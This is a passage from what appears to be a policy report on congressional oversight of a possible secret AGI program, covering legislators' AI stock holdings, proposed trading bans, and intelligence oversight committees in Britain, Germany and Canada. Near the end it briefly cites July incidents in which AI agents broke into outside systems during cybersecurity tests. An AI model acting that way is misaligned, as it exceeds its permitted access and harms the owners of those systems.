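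The STOCK Act does not limit what members may own, and House and Senate rules add little. A Senate rule forbids senators to use their position to pass a law whose main purpose is to benefit only themselves, their families or a limited class to which they belong. House members are not supposed to vote on matters in which they have a direct financial interest, but by long practice each member decides for herself whether she has one, and owning shares along with thousands of other people does not normally count. Executive branch officials face a criminal law against working on matters in which they have a financial interest. A Pentagon official with a substantial holding in a chipmaker could go to prison for working on its contract, but a representative who oversees her and has the same holding could vote to enlarge that contract.

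Congress is stricter with its staff than with its members. Senate rules require most committee staff to sell any substantial holding that their committee's work could directly affect, unless they get written permission to keep it or agree to stay out of the matter. The Senate Armed Services Committee goes further and bars its staff, but not its senators, from holding shares in defense contractors.

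Reformers have proposed several ways to limit members' conflicts, and secrecy weakens each in a different way.

| Approach | What a member must do | Weakness when the program is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report holdings and trades | The public doesn't know which companies work for the program |
| Recusal | Stay out of decisions that affect her holdings | Her absence could reveal a contractor, and a small committee loses a vote |
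| Blind trust | Give an independent trustee control of her assets | She knows what she put in until the trustee sells it |
| Ban on purchases | Buy no new shares | She keeps the shares she already has |
| Ban on ownership | Sell her individual shares | She may still have other financial ties to a contractor |

Secrecy weakens financial disclosure more than it weakens other safeguards, because disclosure depends on reporters and voters comparing a member's shares with her votes. A cleared committee's votes and the contracts of the programs it oversees are often secret.

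### Whether legislators beat the market

Studies of legislators' stock trading profits have reached conflicting results. Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues (2004) found that a portfolio copying US senators' purchases from 1993 to 1998 would have beaten the market by 0.85 percentage points a month. Their 2011 study of House members' trades from 1985 to 2001 found an advantage of 0.55 points a month, or more than 6 percent a year.

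Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2013) examined members' holdings between 2004 and 2008, as well as their trades, and found that their portfolios did worse than the market by two to three percent a year. William Belmont, Bruce Sacerdote and colleagues (2022) studied trades reported under the STOCK Act and found that the shares senators bought did slightly worse than similar shares. The 2004–08 data predate the law, so the difference between older and newer studies may come more from the years and methods the researchers chose than from changes in members' behavior caused by the law or publicity.

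*"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, a 2025 working paper by Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou, compares the trades of legislators who rose to leadership posts with those of similar members who did not. The two groups' trades performed about equally well before the promotions, but afterward the leaders' trades did better by up to 47 percentage points a year. The gains were larger when a leader's party controlled the chamber. Leaders also tended to sell shares before regulators acted against a company and to buy shares before a company won government contracts.

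The comparison over time makes it unlikely that leaders were better investors to begin with. But the sample included only about twenty leaders, and a few households' lucky bets on technology shares could account for much of such a large number. The finding about leaders still matters more here than an average for all 535 members, because party leaders hold four of the Gang of Eight's seats and choose the members of the intelligence committees.

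None of these studies measures whether owning shares in a company changes how a member oversees it. A senator with a large stake in a contractor could earn poor returns and still resist cutting the contractor's program.

### Holdings in artificial intelligence

One in five members of Congress reported household investments in AI developers or in the chips, cloud services and data centers they use, according to *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry* (Moore, 2026). A version of the analysis in The Nation, *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom*, counted 106 members, with holdings worth between $82.8 million and $325 million. The range is wide because members disclose values only in broad bands. At least 44 of the 106 sat on committees that handle subjects such as AI safety, semiconductors and trade with China.

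Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee (HPSCI) and co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, is one of the largest investors. He reported household holdings of $8.5 million to $38 million in companies that include Microsoft and Nvidia. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* reported his explanation that a third party manages the investments and that he does not make the decisions. That answers the suspicion that he trades on secrets, but he still knows what his household owns. If Himes pursues the Nvidia questions next year as promised, HPSCI will investigate a company in which at least one member has a stake.

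The armed services and appropriations committees, which control most military money, have similar cases:

- Gil Cisneros, a California Democrat on House Armed Services, bought up to $1.2 million of shares this year in companies that included Nvidia and Amazon. He also traded in Palantir, a defense contractor.
- Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the same committee, owned $100,000 to $300,000 of shares related to data centers as of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Politicians attack data centers while profiting from their construction* (2026). He was reportedly behind a clause in this year's defense bill to fund data centers on military bases. His campaign says that managers choose his investments without consulting him.
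- Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs Senate Appropriations and also sits on SSCI, has a husband with an estimated $300,000 to $800,000 in AI-related investments. Her staff told the magazine that she invests in index funds and has never personally traded individual stocks.

*1 in 10 Members of Congress Traded Stocks Their Committees Oversee*, an analysis by the data company Kadoa, found 55 members whose households traded shares in companies under their own committees between January 2025 and October 2026. The list includes three members from each chamber's armed services committee but none from the intelligence committees. That absence is weak evidence that intelligence committee members have fewer conflicts of interest, because Kadoa used public records of federal spending, which leave out classified contracts.

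Legislators do not always favor the companies they or their families invest in. In August, Ro Khanna, another California Democrat on House Armed Services, proposed banning data centers near homes and schools, although his wife and children reportedly own between $3.4 million and $8.4 million in AI infrastructure companies. Many members with smaller holdings probably do not always vote to benefit their investments either, since one vote seldom moves a share price much. A cleared committee is different because it is so small that a few members could end a contract.

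### The stock bans before Congress

On July 22, 2026, the House voted 232 to 198 to pass a bill restricting members' stock trading, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). Republicans had attached a voter identification requirement, and Democrats blocked the bill in the Senate.

Representative Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, then brought back a nearly identical bill without the voter provision. It would stop members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying shares in publicly traded companies. They could keep shares they already owned and sell them after giving seven to fourteen days' public notice. Violators would pay $2,000 or 10 percent of the trade, whichever was greater, and give up the profit. Griffiths (2026), in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*, reported criticism of this approach from both parties. Hakeem Jeffries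 called it "cosmetic", according to *Speaker-In-Waiting Jeffries Is A ‘No’ On Banning Congress From Buying Stocks* (2026) on the partisan blog Freedom Bunker.

On December 1, Republican leaders withdrew the bill because members of their own party wanted a stricter one. Many of these members preferred a proposal by Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, to ban members from owning or trading shares, according to UA.News' *US House postpones stock trading ban*. Leaders told them that a full ban could hurt members financially, according to a CNN report in Kahawatungu's *Speaker Johnson forced to pull stock trading bill after GOP revolt*. Within days the two sides agreed to start from a bill by Brian Fitzpatrick, a member of HPSCI, that covers senior officials in all three branches. They planned a vote for December 9 but had not settled which exceptions to allow,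 according to HeadTopics' *Congreso propone prohibir acciónes a legisladores, Trump y jueces*. Democrats have promised their own ban in 2027 but have not decided whether it would force members to sell.

Steil's version would do little to stop members from profiting from a secret AI program. Gottheimer's household could keep all its current holdings, and members could still buy shares in private companies. In December 2025 the husband of Lisa McClain, who chairs the House Republican Conference, bought up to $250,000 of private stock in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Days later the Pentagon announced that it would integrate the company's technology. Nothing public shows that McClain knew of the plan, but a ban limited to public companies would have allowed the purchase even if she had.

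### A ban for one committee

Each chamber could instead require its members to sell such holdings before they join a particular committee, without the consent of the other chamber or the president. For HPSCI, the next Speaker could do this informally by declining to appoint anyone who had not sold. The general bills have stalled partly over whether to cover the White House, and a rule for one committee would avoid that argument.

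Such a rule could be stricter than any ban that would pass the whole Congress. It could cover private companies, funds that invest mainly in technology, and spouses' holdings. Members would have to sell before their first briefing, because selling afterward might itself be trading on secret information. The rule should apply to all individual shares, since a list of forbidden companies would reveal the contractors to foreign intelligence services. Members could still own broad index funds. Large technology companies make up a sizable part of those funds, but a member who held them would have much the same interest as any other saver.

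Some members would lose money by selling. Unlike members of Congress, executive officials who must sell their shares can postpone the tax on their gains, so fairness would require a change in tax law. The leaders who worry about members' finances are also worried about recruitment, especially for committees that already offer little to an ambitious legislator. But by Moore's count four-fifths of Congress reports no AI investments, so party leaders would have plenty of candidates for 44 seats, although they might have to pass over some who know the industry well.

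A narrow ban also misses appropriators, who can restore money that an intelligence committee cuts, and party leaders, who receive the most restricted briefings. It would work better if it required anyone regularly briefed on the program to sell, whatever committee they sat on. When a program's money passes through several committees, a general ban on ownership would be simpler and harder to evade. A narrow ban is still worth adopting first, because the general ban may fail again and the two do not conflict.

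### Interests that no stock ban reaches

A member who owns no shares in an AI company may still need its goodwill at election time. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million promised by donors such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the regulation debate. Money on both sides makes one view less likely to prevail in public debate. But a contractor in a secret program would know how the oversight committee had treated it, while voters and rival donors would not.

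Local projects create a similar interest even when the member receives no payment. Collins used her position to obtain $6.2 million for a computing center in Maine, even though 76 percent of Mainers oppose more data centers. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had many members from states with weapons laboratories and plants. A legislature can keep such members off a committee or limit their number, but it cannot remove this interest by requiring them to sell an asset. Excluding all of them would be difficult if the program's data centers were spread across many states, and its managers would have a reason to spread them.

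Members may also hope for a job with a contractor after leaving Congress. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican and former CIA officer who served on HPSCI, joined OpenAI's board in 2021, a few months after leaving Congress. He broke no rule, and nothing suggests he had favored the company, which did little government work then. Federal law bars former representatives from lobbying Congress for one year and former senators for two, but it lets them advise companies or join their boards immediately. A longer ban on working for the program's contractors would be easier to justify for committee members than for their staff, since former members can find work in many fields. It would have to cover board seats and paid advice as well as lobbying. A former member who could not name the contractors publicly would need a confidential ruling from the ethics committee before accepting an offer.

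## Committees in Britain, Germany and Canada

Members of Congress who oversee secret programs may hope to work for a contractor afterward. In Britain and Canada the more likely reward is a job in the government, because the prime minister chooses ministers, normally from Parliament. Paul Murphy left the chair of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) in January 2008 to join the cabinet. His successor, Margaret Beckett, had been responsible for two of the three intelligence agencies as foreign secretary until June 2007, and she returned to government in October 2008. In December 2024 David McGuinty went straight from chairing Canada's committee to running the ministry responsible for the country's domestic intelligence service.

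None of these moves broke a rule, and a former overseer may make a better minister. But an ambitious member of the governing party has a strong reason not to embarrass the prime minister, so the rules on appointment, removal, staff and secrecy have to do more to protect the committee's independence. The table compares these rules. Canadian law gives several of these powers to the "Governor in Council", which in practice means the cabinet.

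| Question | Britain | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | Each house of Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | The Bundestag, by a majority of all its members | The cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation |
| Who can remove them? | The house that appointed them, by a vote | Nobody at will, but a member who leaves his or her parliamentary group loses the seat | The cabinet, at any time |
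| Who employs the staff? | The Cabinet Office, a government department | The Bundestag's administration | A secretariat of public servants whose director the cabinet appoints |
| What can the government withhold? | Most current operations, and sensitive information that a minister vetoes | Sources, some personal information and the government's internal deliberations | Cabinet secrets, sources, active police investigations and some operational information |
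| Who controls publication? | The prime minister can have passages removed | The panel, by a two-thirds vote, for comments on a particular case | The prime minister can order a revised version |

### Britain's elected chair

Until 2013 the British prime minister controlled membership almost completely. Under the UK Parliament's *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, the prime minister appointed all nine members, after consulting the leader of the opposition, and named the chairman. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* let the House of Commons and the House of Lords appoint the members, and let the members choose their own chair. The prime minister still nominates every candidate after the same consultation, so nobody can join without the prime minister's approval.

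The Act also let the committee examine operations, though usually not current ones. *Powers and Safeguards*, a chapter of an official review of surveillance law, notes that the committee is not responsible for reviewing ongoing operations.

Two reports on the same subject allow a rough comparison of the committee before and after its reform. In 2007 it said it had found no evidence that British agencies were complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners outside the law. In 2018 it reported 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to renditions, and three in which they had paid or offered to pay for one. The 2013 Act probably helped by strengthening the committee's right to see the agencies' papers. But by 2018 the committee could also draw on years of lawsuits, police inquiries and documents that outsiders had found in Libya. Even then, the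 government refused to let it question most of the officers involved, so the committee decided that it could not finish the inquiry properly and published what it had.

The new way of choosing the chair faced its first serious test in July 2020. Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former transport secretary, as chair, and five of the nine members were Conservatives. One of the five, Julian Lewis, had previously served on the committee and chaired the Commons Defence Committee. The four opposition members voted for Lewis, and his own vote gave him a five-to-four win. The Conservatives expelled him from their parliamentary party the same day and accused him of working with Labour for his own advantage. Lewis replied that the 2013 Act had deliberately taken the choice of chair away from the prime minister. He said he had not answered a text message asking him to vote for Grayling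 because he thought the request improper.

Lewis was expelled from the Conservative parliamentary party but remained chair, because only the Commons could remove him from the committee. The government had a majority of 80 and could probably have won a vote to remove him, but ministers would have had to propose it in public and defend it in debate, and they didn't try. The party readmitted him that December. According to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Committee Membership*, Grayling had left the committee in August.

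The Commons uses its power of removal for routine changes of membership. In January 2024, it replaced Maria Eagle, who had joined Labour's front bench, with her sister Angela (Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, 2024).

### The Russia report and the committee's staff

Lewis's first task was to publish a report on Russian interference that the previous committee had finished in March 2019. That committee's chairman, Dominic Grieve, had also kept his post after losing his place in the Conservative parliamentary party, in his case over Brexit. After the agencies had checked the report for secrets, the committee sent it to Johnson on October 17, 2019. Grieve wanted to publish it before the general election and said there was no good reason left for delay.

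Johnson had not released the report when Parliament dissolved on November 6. He cleared it on December 13, the day after he won the election, but by then there was no committee to publish it, because members lose their posts whenever Parliament dissolves. The government took until July 2020 to nominate new members. The committee published the report on July 21, six days after it elected Lewis. Among other criticisms, the report faulted the government for not having sought evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

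The delay mattered more than the redactions. Reports go first to the prime minister, who can require the committee to remove material that would harm the agencies' work. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament says that, in practice, the agencies must show clearly how publication would do damage before it agrees to a cut, and that the published text marks each cut. Readers can see the gaps, and a government that cuts too much will attract questions. Delay leaves no such trace in the report. The Act sets no deadline for the prime minister to clear a report or nominate a new committee, so a prime minister who dislikes a finding can keep it from voters until after an election without disputing it.

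The committee's staff also depend on the government, because they work for the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and contains some of the intelligence bodies that the committee oversees. In 2025 the chair, Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, complained that the committee's budget had not grown since 2013, although spending on the organizations it oversees had risen by about £3 billion. He warned that the committee might soon be unable to do its job. He also said that an oversight body should not rely on a department it oversees for its staff and money.

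Someone in the Cabinet Office could plausibly have held the budget down for ordinary reasons, as governments do with small offices, but the effect on the committee would be the same. An American committee gets its money from its chamber, and the agencies influence its staff mainly through security clearances. A British committee that wanted more investigators would have to ask the government for them.

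### Germany's absolute majority

The Bundestag, the elected chamber of Germany's federal parliament, votes separately on each member of its Parliamentary Control Panel. The law, as reproduced in Reporter ohne Grenzen's *Gesetz über die parlamentarische Kontrolle nachrichtendienstlicher Tätigkeit des Bundes* (2016), makes the government subject to the panel's oversight for the work of the domestic, foreign and military intelligence services. Parties nominate candidates, but each needs votes from more than half of all Bundestag members, currently 316 of 630. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

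On paper, a member who wins a seat on Germany's oversight panel has strong rights. Any member can demand a meeting and a briefing. The panel can read files, visit the agencies and question their employees, and since 2016 it has had a permanent representative with a staff to investigate for it. The government may refuse information only for reasons listed in law, and the responsible minister must explain a refusal if the panel asks. Two-thirds of the panel's members can take the dispute to the Federal Constitutional Court.

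In June 2025, five parliamentary groups nominated nine people for the nine seats on Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wahl der Mitglieder des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums gemäß Artikel 45d des Grundgesetzes* (2025). The governing coalition nominated three members of the Christian Democratic group (CDU/CSU) and two Social Democrats (SPD). The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), the largest opposition party, nominated two people, and the Greens and the Left Party nominated one each. The Bundestag elected the five coalition candidates and the Green candidate, Konstantin von Notz, but rejected both AfD candidates and Heidi Reichinnek, one of the Left Party's leaders.

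The Left then nominated Clara Bünger, a deputy leader of its group, who lost in November 2025 and again in May 2026. ZDFheute's *AfD und Linke wieder nicht im Geheimdienst-Ausschuss vertreten* reports the May vote counts, which show how differently members regarded the candidates.

| Candidate | Party | Yes | No | Abstained | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara Bünger | The Left | 250 | 305 | 31 | 12 |
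| Gerold Otten | AfD | 167 | 406 | 12 | 13 |
| Martin Hess | AfD | 162 | 419 | 7 | 10 |

The AfD has about 150 seats, so its candidates won few votes from other parties. Bünger won far more votes than the Left's 64 seats. But even with every Social Democrat, Green and Left vote, she would have been nearly fifty short, so she needed votes from the CDU/CSU or the AfD. The CDU's party congress resolved in 2018 not to cooperate with the AfD or the Left, so the largest governing party can in effect veto candidates from two of the three opposition groups.

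Sonja Eichwede, a Social Democrat on the panel, was shocked by Bünger's first defeat and considered her qualified, according to the regional news site osna.fm. Eichwede belongs to the coalition and knows what the panel's work requires, so her opinion is better evidence of Bünger's suitability than the Left's own complaints.

The opposition holds nearly half the seats in the Bundestag but only one of the six filled seats on the panel. In Presse Augsburg's *Bünger pocht auf mehr Kontrolle der Geheimdienste durch Opposition*, Bünger described this as the government overseeing itself. That is an exaggeration as long as von Notz can still call meetings. But the empty seats also let the coalition decide alone when the panel's members may comment publicly on a case. The panel's business is secret, and such comments need the approval of two-thirds of the members present. If all nine seats were full,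 the five coalition members would need an opposition vote to reach six. With six seats filled, four votes are enough. Once comment is approved, each member may publish a dissent.

### What the German courts have allowed

A Bundestag majority also excluded a party in the 1980s, when it left the Greens off a five-member body that approved the intelligence agencies' secret budgets. In 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the exclusion because of the need for secrecy, though two judges dissented. Forty years later the oversight panel's only opposition member is a Green, von Notz, who chaired the panel when his party was in government.

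The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof (2024), Bavaria's constitutional court, rejected the AfD's claim that the state parliament had wrongly refused all its candidates for the Bavarian control panel. It held that a party has no right to seats in proportion to its size. But it also said that the majority may not abuse its freedom to choose members, and that the opposition as a whole needs adequate representation on the panel so that the minority can take part in oversight.

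Two months later the Federal Constitutional Court rejected AfD complaints about the election and removal of Bundestag committee chairs (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Unsuccessful Organstreit application by the AfD parliamentary group in the German Bundestag*, 2024). That case was about chairing ordinary committees, whose work any member of the Bundestag can follow through colleagues or public papers. A party without a seat on the cleared control panel, however, learns almost nothing of what the panel does.

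Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a constitutional lawyer, called Bünger's exclusion "constitutionally questionable" in osna.fm's *Constitutional Expert Questions Exclusion of Left MP from Intelligence Oversight Committee*. She argued that committees which do the full parliament's work must reflect its balance of parties. Her nomination to the Federal Constitutional Court had failed a few months earlier because CDU/CSU members opposed her. The Bavarian test would not settle the question at the federal level either, because even if it applied, judges would have to decide whether one opposition member in six is adequate.

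### Trust and a voice for outsiders

The vote exists because the agencies tell more to people they trust. Marc Henrichmann, the panel's CDU chair, defended the exclusions in *Henrichmann verteidigt Ausgrenzungen im Geheimdienst-Gremium* (2026), saying that "enemies of our democracy" had no place on it and that candidates had to convince the other members of their good intentions.

His argument is strongest against the AfD. The domestic intelligence agency has monitored the party as a suspected extremist organization, so an AfD member would be overseeing people watching his colleagues. Other parties also fear that secrets could reach Russia through AfD politicians. But one AfD member, the former prosecutor Roman Reusch, sat on the panel from 2018 to 2021, and nothing public suggests that he leaked. The AfD's parliamentary manager, Bernd Baumann, told a news agency that the candidates rejected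 in May were a police officer and a career military officer. He said the vote therefore had nothing to do with competence, which may be true, but the objection was to their party.

The argument is much weaker against the Left. Its members served on the panel in earlier years, according to MOPO's *AfD und Linke wieder nicht ins Geheimdienst-Gremium gewählt*. Henrichmann gave the same reason for rejecting both parties. In a secret ballot, members of parliament can vote against a security risk, a persistent critic or a political opponent without giving a reason, and nobody can tell which motive decided the result.

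The rule also stops protecting the agencies once the distrusted party is large enough. In Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state, the AfD holds 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament. In November 2026 its two candidates for the state's four-member control panel received 44 votes, two more than they needed, so at least five members from other parties supported them (Deutschlandfunk's *AfD erhält zwei Sitze im Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremium in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026)). In December the panel chose one of them, the parliament's president, as its chairman, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Politiker führt künftig Kontrollgremium für Verfassungsschutz* (2026). The agency he now oversees has classified the AfD's state branch as a confirmed right-wing extremist group since November 2023.

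The vote in the chamber thus excluded the Left, which could not have controlled the federal panel, but did not stop the AfD from leading a state one. A conflict-of-interest rule would address the problem more directly. If an agency had a party under surveillance, the rule could bar the party's members from the agency's files on the party but still let them oversee the rest of the agency's work. Because the agency decides whom to watch, though, it would have some say over who may oversee it, so judges would first have to check its classification of the party.

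### Canada's committee of parliamentarians

Of the three committees, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) has the closest ties to the executive. Under the *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (Justice Canada, 2017), it is not a committee of Parliament, although all its members sit there. It has up to eleven members, including at most three senators and at most five MPs from the governing party.

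The cabinet appoints all the members of Canada's committee, including the chair, on the prime minister's recommendation. The prime minister must consult the leaders of the larger opposition parties but doesn't have to accept their choices. Members serve "during pleasure", so the cabinet can dismiss them at any time. They also need a government security clearance, which British and American legislators do not. The argument that an agency able to vet legislators could choose its own overseers therefore applies to Canada.

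A minister can block a review of an ongoing operation, or refuse to provide certain operational information, if the minister thinks the review or disclosure would harm national security. That decision is final, and the Act bars the committee from challenging it in court. The prime minister can also order the committee to remove sensitive material from a report before Parliament receives it.

However, the Act makes some of these refusals visible. A minister who blocks a review or withholds information must give the committee reasons, and reasons for withholding information also go to a separate expert review agency. The committee's annual report must state how many times ministers refused in the preceding year. A revised report must be labeled as revised and explain how much changed and why. The prime minister must present it to Parliament within 30 sitting days. The Act also lets the secretariat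 hire lawyers and technical experts to advise any individual member. SSCI's rules on consultants make this much harder.

### The laboratory documents

In 2021 the House of Commons showed how little it trusted this arrangement. Two scientists at the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, which handles the most dangerous viruses, had lost their jobs after a security investigation, and opposition members wanted the documents about the case. Justin Trudeau's minority Liberal government gave a parliamentary committee heavily redacted copies and sent the full set to NSICOP, which it called the proper place for secrets.

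That June, McGuinty, NSICOP's chairman, told the House that the committee could not see cabinet secrets, the identities of confidential sources or material on active police investigations, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He emphasized that its members could not claim parliamentary privilege, the legal protection for what legislators say in Parliament, if they disclosed secrets without permission. The opposition took this as confirmation that NSICOP was the wrong body, because it would be judging the government of the prime minister who appointed it and could censor it, and its members could not tell the House what they had found.

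The House ordered the government to hand over unredacted documents, and the government refused. On June 21 the Speaker reprimanded the head of the public health agency in the chamber, the first such reprimand of a non-member in more than a century. The government asked a court to block the order, and the Conservatives pulled their members out of NSICOP. An election that summer ended the order and the lawsuit.

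The parties later agreed on a different method. A small group of members from several parties read everything, and three retired judges decided what could be published. The documents, released in February 2024, showed that the scientists had hidden their dealings with Chinese institutions. The members who had read them concluded that the government had redacted much of the material to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect national security. Canada's government could have refused this arrangement if it had held a majority, but it needed other parties' votes.

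### The 2024 report on foreign interference

NSICOP was willing to make serious accusations. In its special report on foreign interference, published in redacted form in June 2024, it said that some members of Parliament had been "witting or semi-witting" participants in other countries' efforts to influence Canadian politics, but it did not name them. The accusation dominated Canadian politics for weeks, and the public had no way to judge whether it was true.

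Party leaders who obtained clearances and read the full text had opposite impressions. Elizabeth May of the Greens said she had found no list of disloyal colleagues, while Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats said he was more alarmed than before. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, refused to seek a clearance, arguing that reading the report would stop him from speaking freely about it. Critics accused him of avoiding responsibility, but Senator Rockefeller's briefing on the surveillance program had likewise made it harder for him to criticize the government.

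The House asked Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, who was already leading a public inquiry into foreign interference, to investigate the claim. In January 2025 she reported that she had found no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament. She was concerned about a few members' contacts with foreign officials, but she thought some of the committee's conclusions were firmer than the intelligence supported.

The committee had judged its fellow politicians more harshly than the evidence justified, perhaps because it accepted the agencies' reports too readily. Hogue could correct it because she had staff, witnesses and access to the same intelligence, and did not owe her position to the committee, but few secret committees have anyone in that role.

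### Members who can go to prison for a speech

Under section 12 of the Act, a member of NSICOP who reveals protected information can't claim parliamentary privilege as other Canadian legislators can, and prosecutors can use what she said in Parliament as evidence against her. She can face up to 14 years in prison, according to Narcity's *Court affirms law curbing spy watchdog members*.

Ryan Alford, a law professor at Lakehead University, argued that Parliament could not restrict free speech in its own chambers without amending the constitution. An Ontario judge agreed, but the province's appeal court reversed the decision in April 2024. On May 1, 2026, in *Alford v. Canada (Attorney General)*, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected Alford's appeal eight to one, with Justice Suzanne Côté dissenting. Justice Malcolm Rowe wrote for the majority that the constitution lets Parliament define and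 limit its members' privileges, as long as it doesn't undermine its own role as a legislature. He considered section 12 narrow because it covers only members who choose to join the committee and only information they receive by serving on it.

The court decided only whether Parliament may impose the limit, not whether it should. On the majority's reasoning, the limit is a small exception to free speech in Parliament because it applies to only a few volunteers. This is awkward for oversight, since those volunteers are the only legislators who know the secrets. In 2014 Dianne Feinstein could give a speech on the Senate floor describing the CIA's search of her staff's files because the US Constitution protected the speech. A Canadian counterpart would have to consider whether a similar speech might be used to prosecute her. The Act lets members disclose information in the course of their duties,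 but a member who relied on that exception could not be sure that a court would later agree with her.

### Comparison with the American committees

Control over removal has the clearest effect of these differences. Lewis and Grieve both lost their party's support but stayed in charge of the British committee. A Canadian prime minister could have dismissed them without a vote, and in Germany they would have lost their committee seats if their parliamentary group had expelled them. HPSCI's members are closer to the Canadian position, although the Speaker, rather than the executive, can remove them.

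Election by the chamber is a weaker safeguard when members are being chosen. A vote of all members keeps a prime minister or Speaker from choosing the committee alone, but the German results show that the majority can still exclude people. The SSCI, where each party's leader fills that party's unreserved seats, is better at including critics. A chamber could combine the two methods by letting each party choose its own members and requiring a public vote, perhaps by two-thirds, to refuse or remove one. That would guarantee outsiders seats, but it would also oblige the agencies to brief people they have good reason to distrust, and agencies tend to disclose less in that position. Henrichmann has said that officials would, in case of doubt, not share especially sensitive information if the AfD led a state government.

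American committees also have a power that the other three lack, since Congress may not normally fund intelligence activities it has not authorized. The British and Canadian committees can only report and recommend. In Germany, a separate group drawn from the budget committee approves the agencies' spending. Without control over money, a committee can't stop a program, and an agency has less reason to answer it promptly. But the British and Canadian committees mostly study past events, so officials can't easily brief them in advance and then claim their consent, as the Bush White House did with congressional leaders.

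Opposition control is harder to arrange in a parliamentary system. In the United States, the party opposing the president often runs at least one of the intelligence committees. A British prime minister with a majority in the Commons will nearly always have a majority on the committee too, which is why Lewis needed the votes of all four opposition members to become chair. Canada's House won its fight over the laboratory documents when the government lacked a majority.

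Germany's oversight panel can take a dispute with the government to the Constitutional Court, but only if two-thirds of its members agree, so a lone critic cannot bring a case. The court has sometimes sided with the government. In 2016 it let officials withhold from a parliamentary inquiry a list of search terms that the NSA had supplied to German intelligence. The United States has no equivalent process, because its law names nobody to settle a dispute between an agency and its committee.

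Canada's published counts of ministers' refusals and Britain's visible redactions would be easier for Congress to copy. They reveal no secrets and, unlike American hearing counts, would give outsiders a measure of how much a program withholds from its overseers.

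## Rules for a committee overseeing a secret AGI program

As of December 4, 2026, the United States has no publicly known secret AGI program. Congress funded the wartime atomic bomb while only a few of its members knew about it, so most legislators might also be among the last to learn of a secret AGI program.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission can only recommend, and Congress has not publicly created such a program, although the headline of The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project style AGI program to outpace China* credited Congress with the idea. President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), but that order started a public effort to speed up scientific research with AI.

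On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, and that it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumer groups and others. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reported that the force will not be a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the end of January 2027.

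The force's membership shows how unclear oversight of an AGI program would be. Clayton answers to the intelligence committees, and the Pentagon's head of research answers mainly to the armed services committees. If the Pentagon ran an AGI program as a waived special access program, the law would normally require it to tell eight members of Congress about it. The program's lawyers could argue that the broader duty to inform the intelligence committees does not apply, because building AI is not an intelligence activity.

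### The dispute over an AI committee

Congress has meanwhile been arguing about a committee for AI in general. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders on September 9 for a bipartisan select committee. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, did the same on September 24, citing the July incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Luján wanted the committee to hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate existing committees without replacing them (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

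Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised the idea again in a November 19 letter to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen (Hickenlooper 2026). Van Hollen said he wanted a joint House-Senate committee. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, also backs a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, because it wants Congress to act on AI systems that do AI research themselves.

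Other senior members objected or did not commit. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Jeffries had declined in October to rule out a select panel. Schumer beat Van Hollen on December 1 and has not said what he thinks of a joint committee.

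The resisting chairs clearly have an interest in keeping their power, but the record of special AI panels supports their position. Earlier working groups produced only basic proposals and road maps, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A new committee without authority over money or legislation could end the same way.

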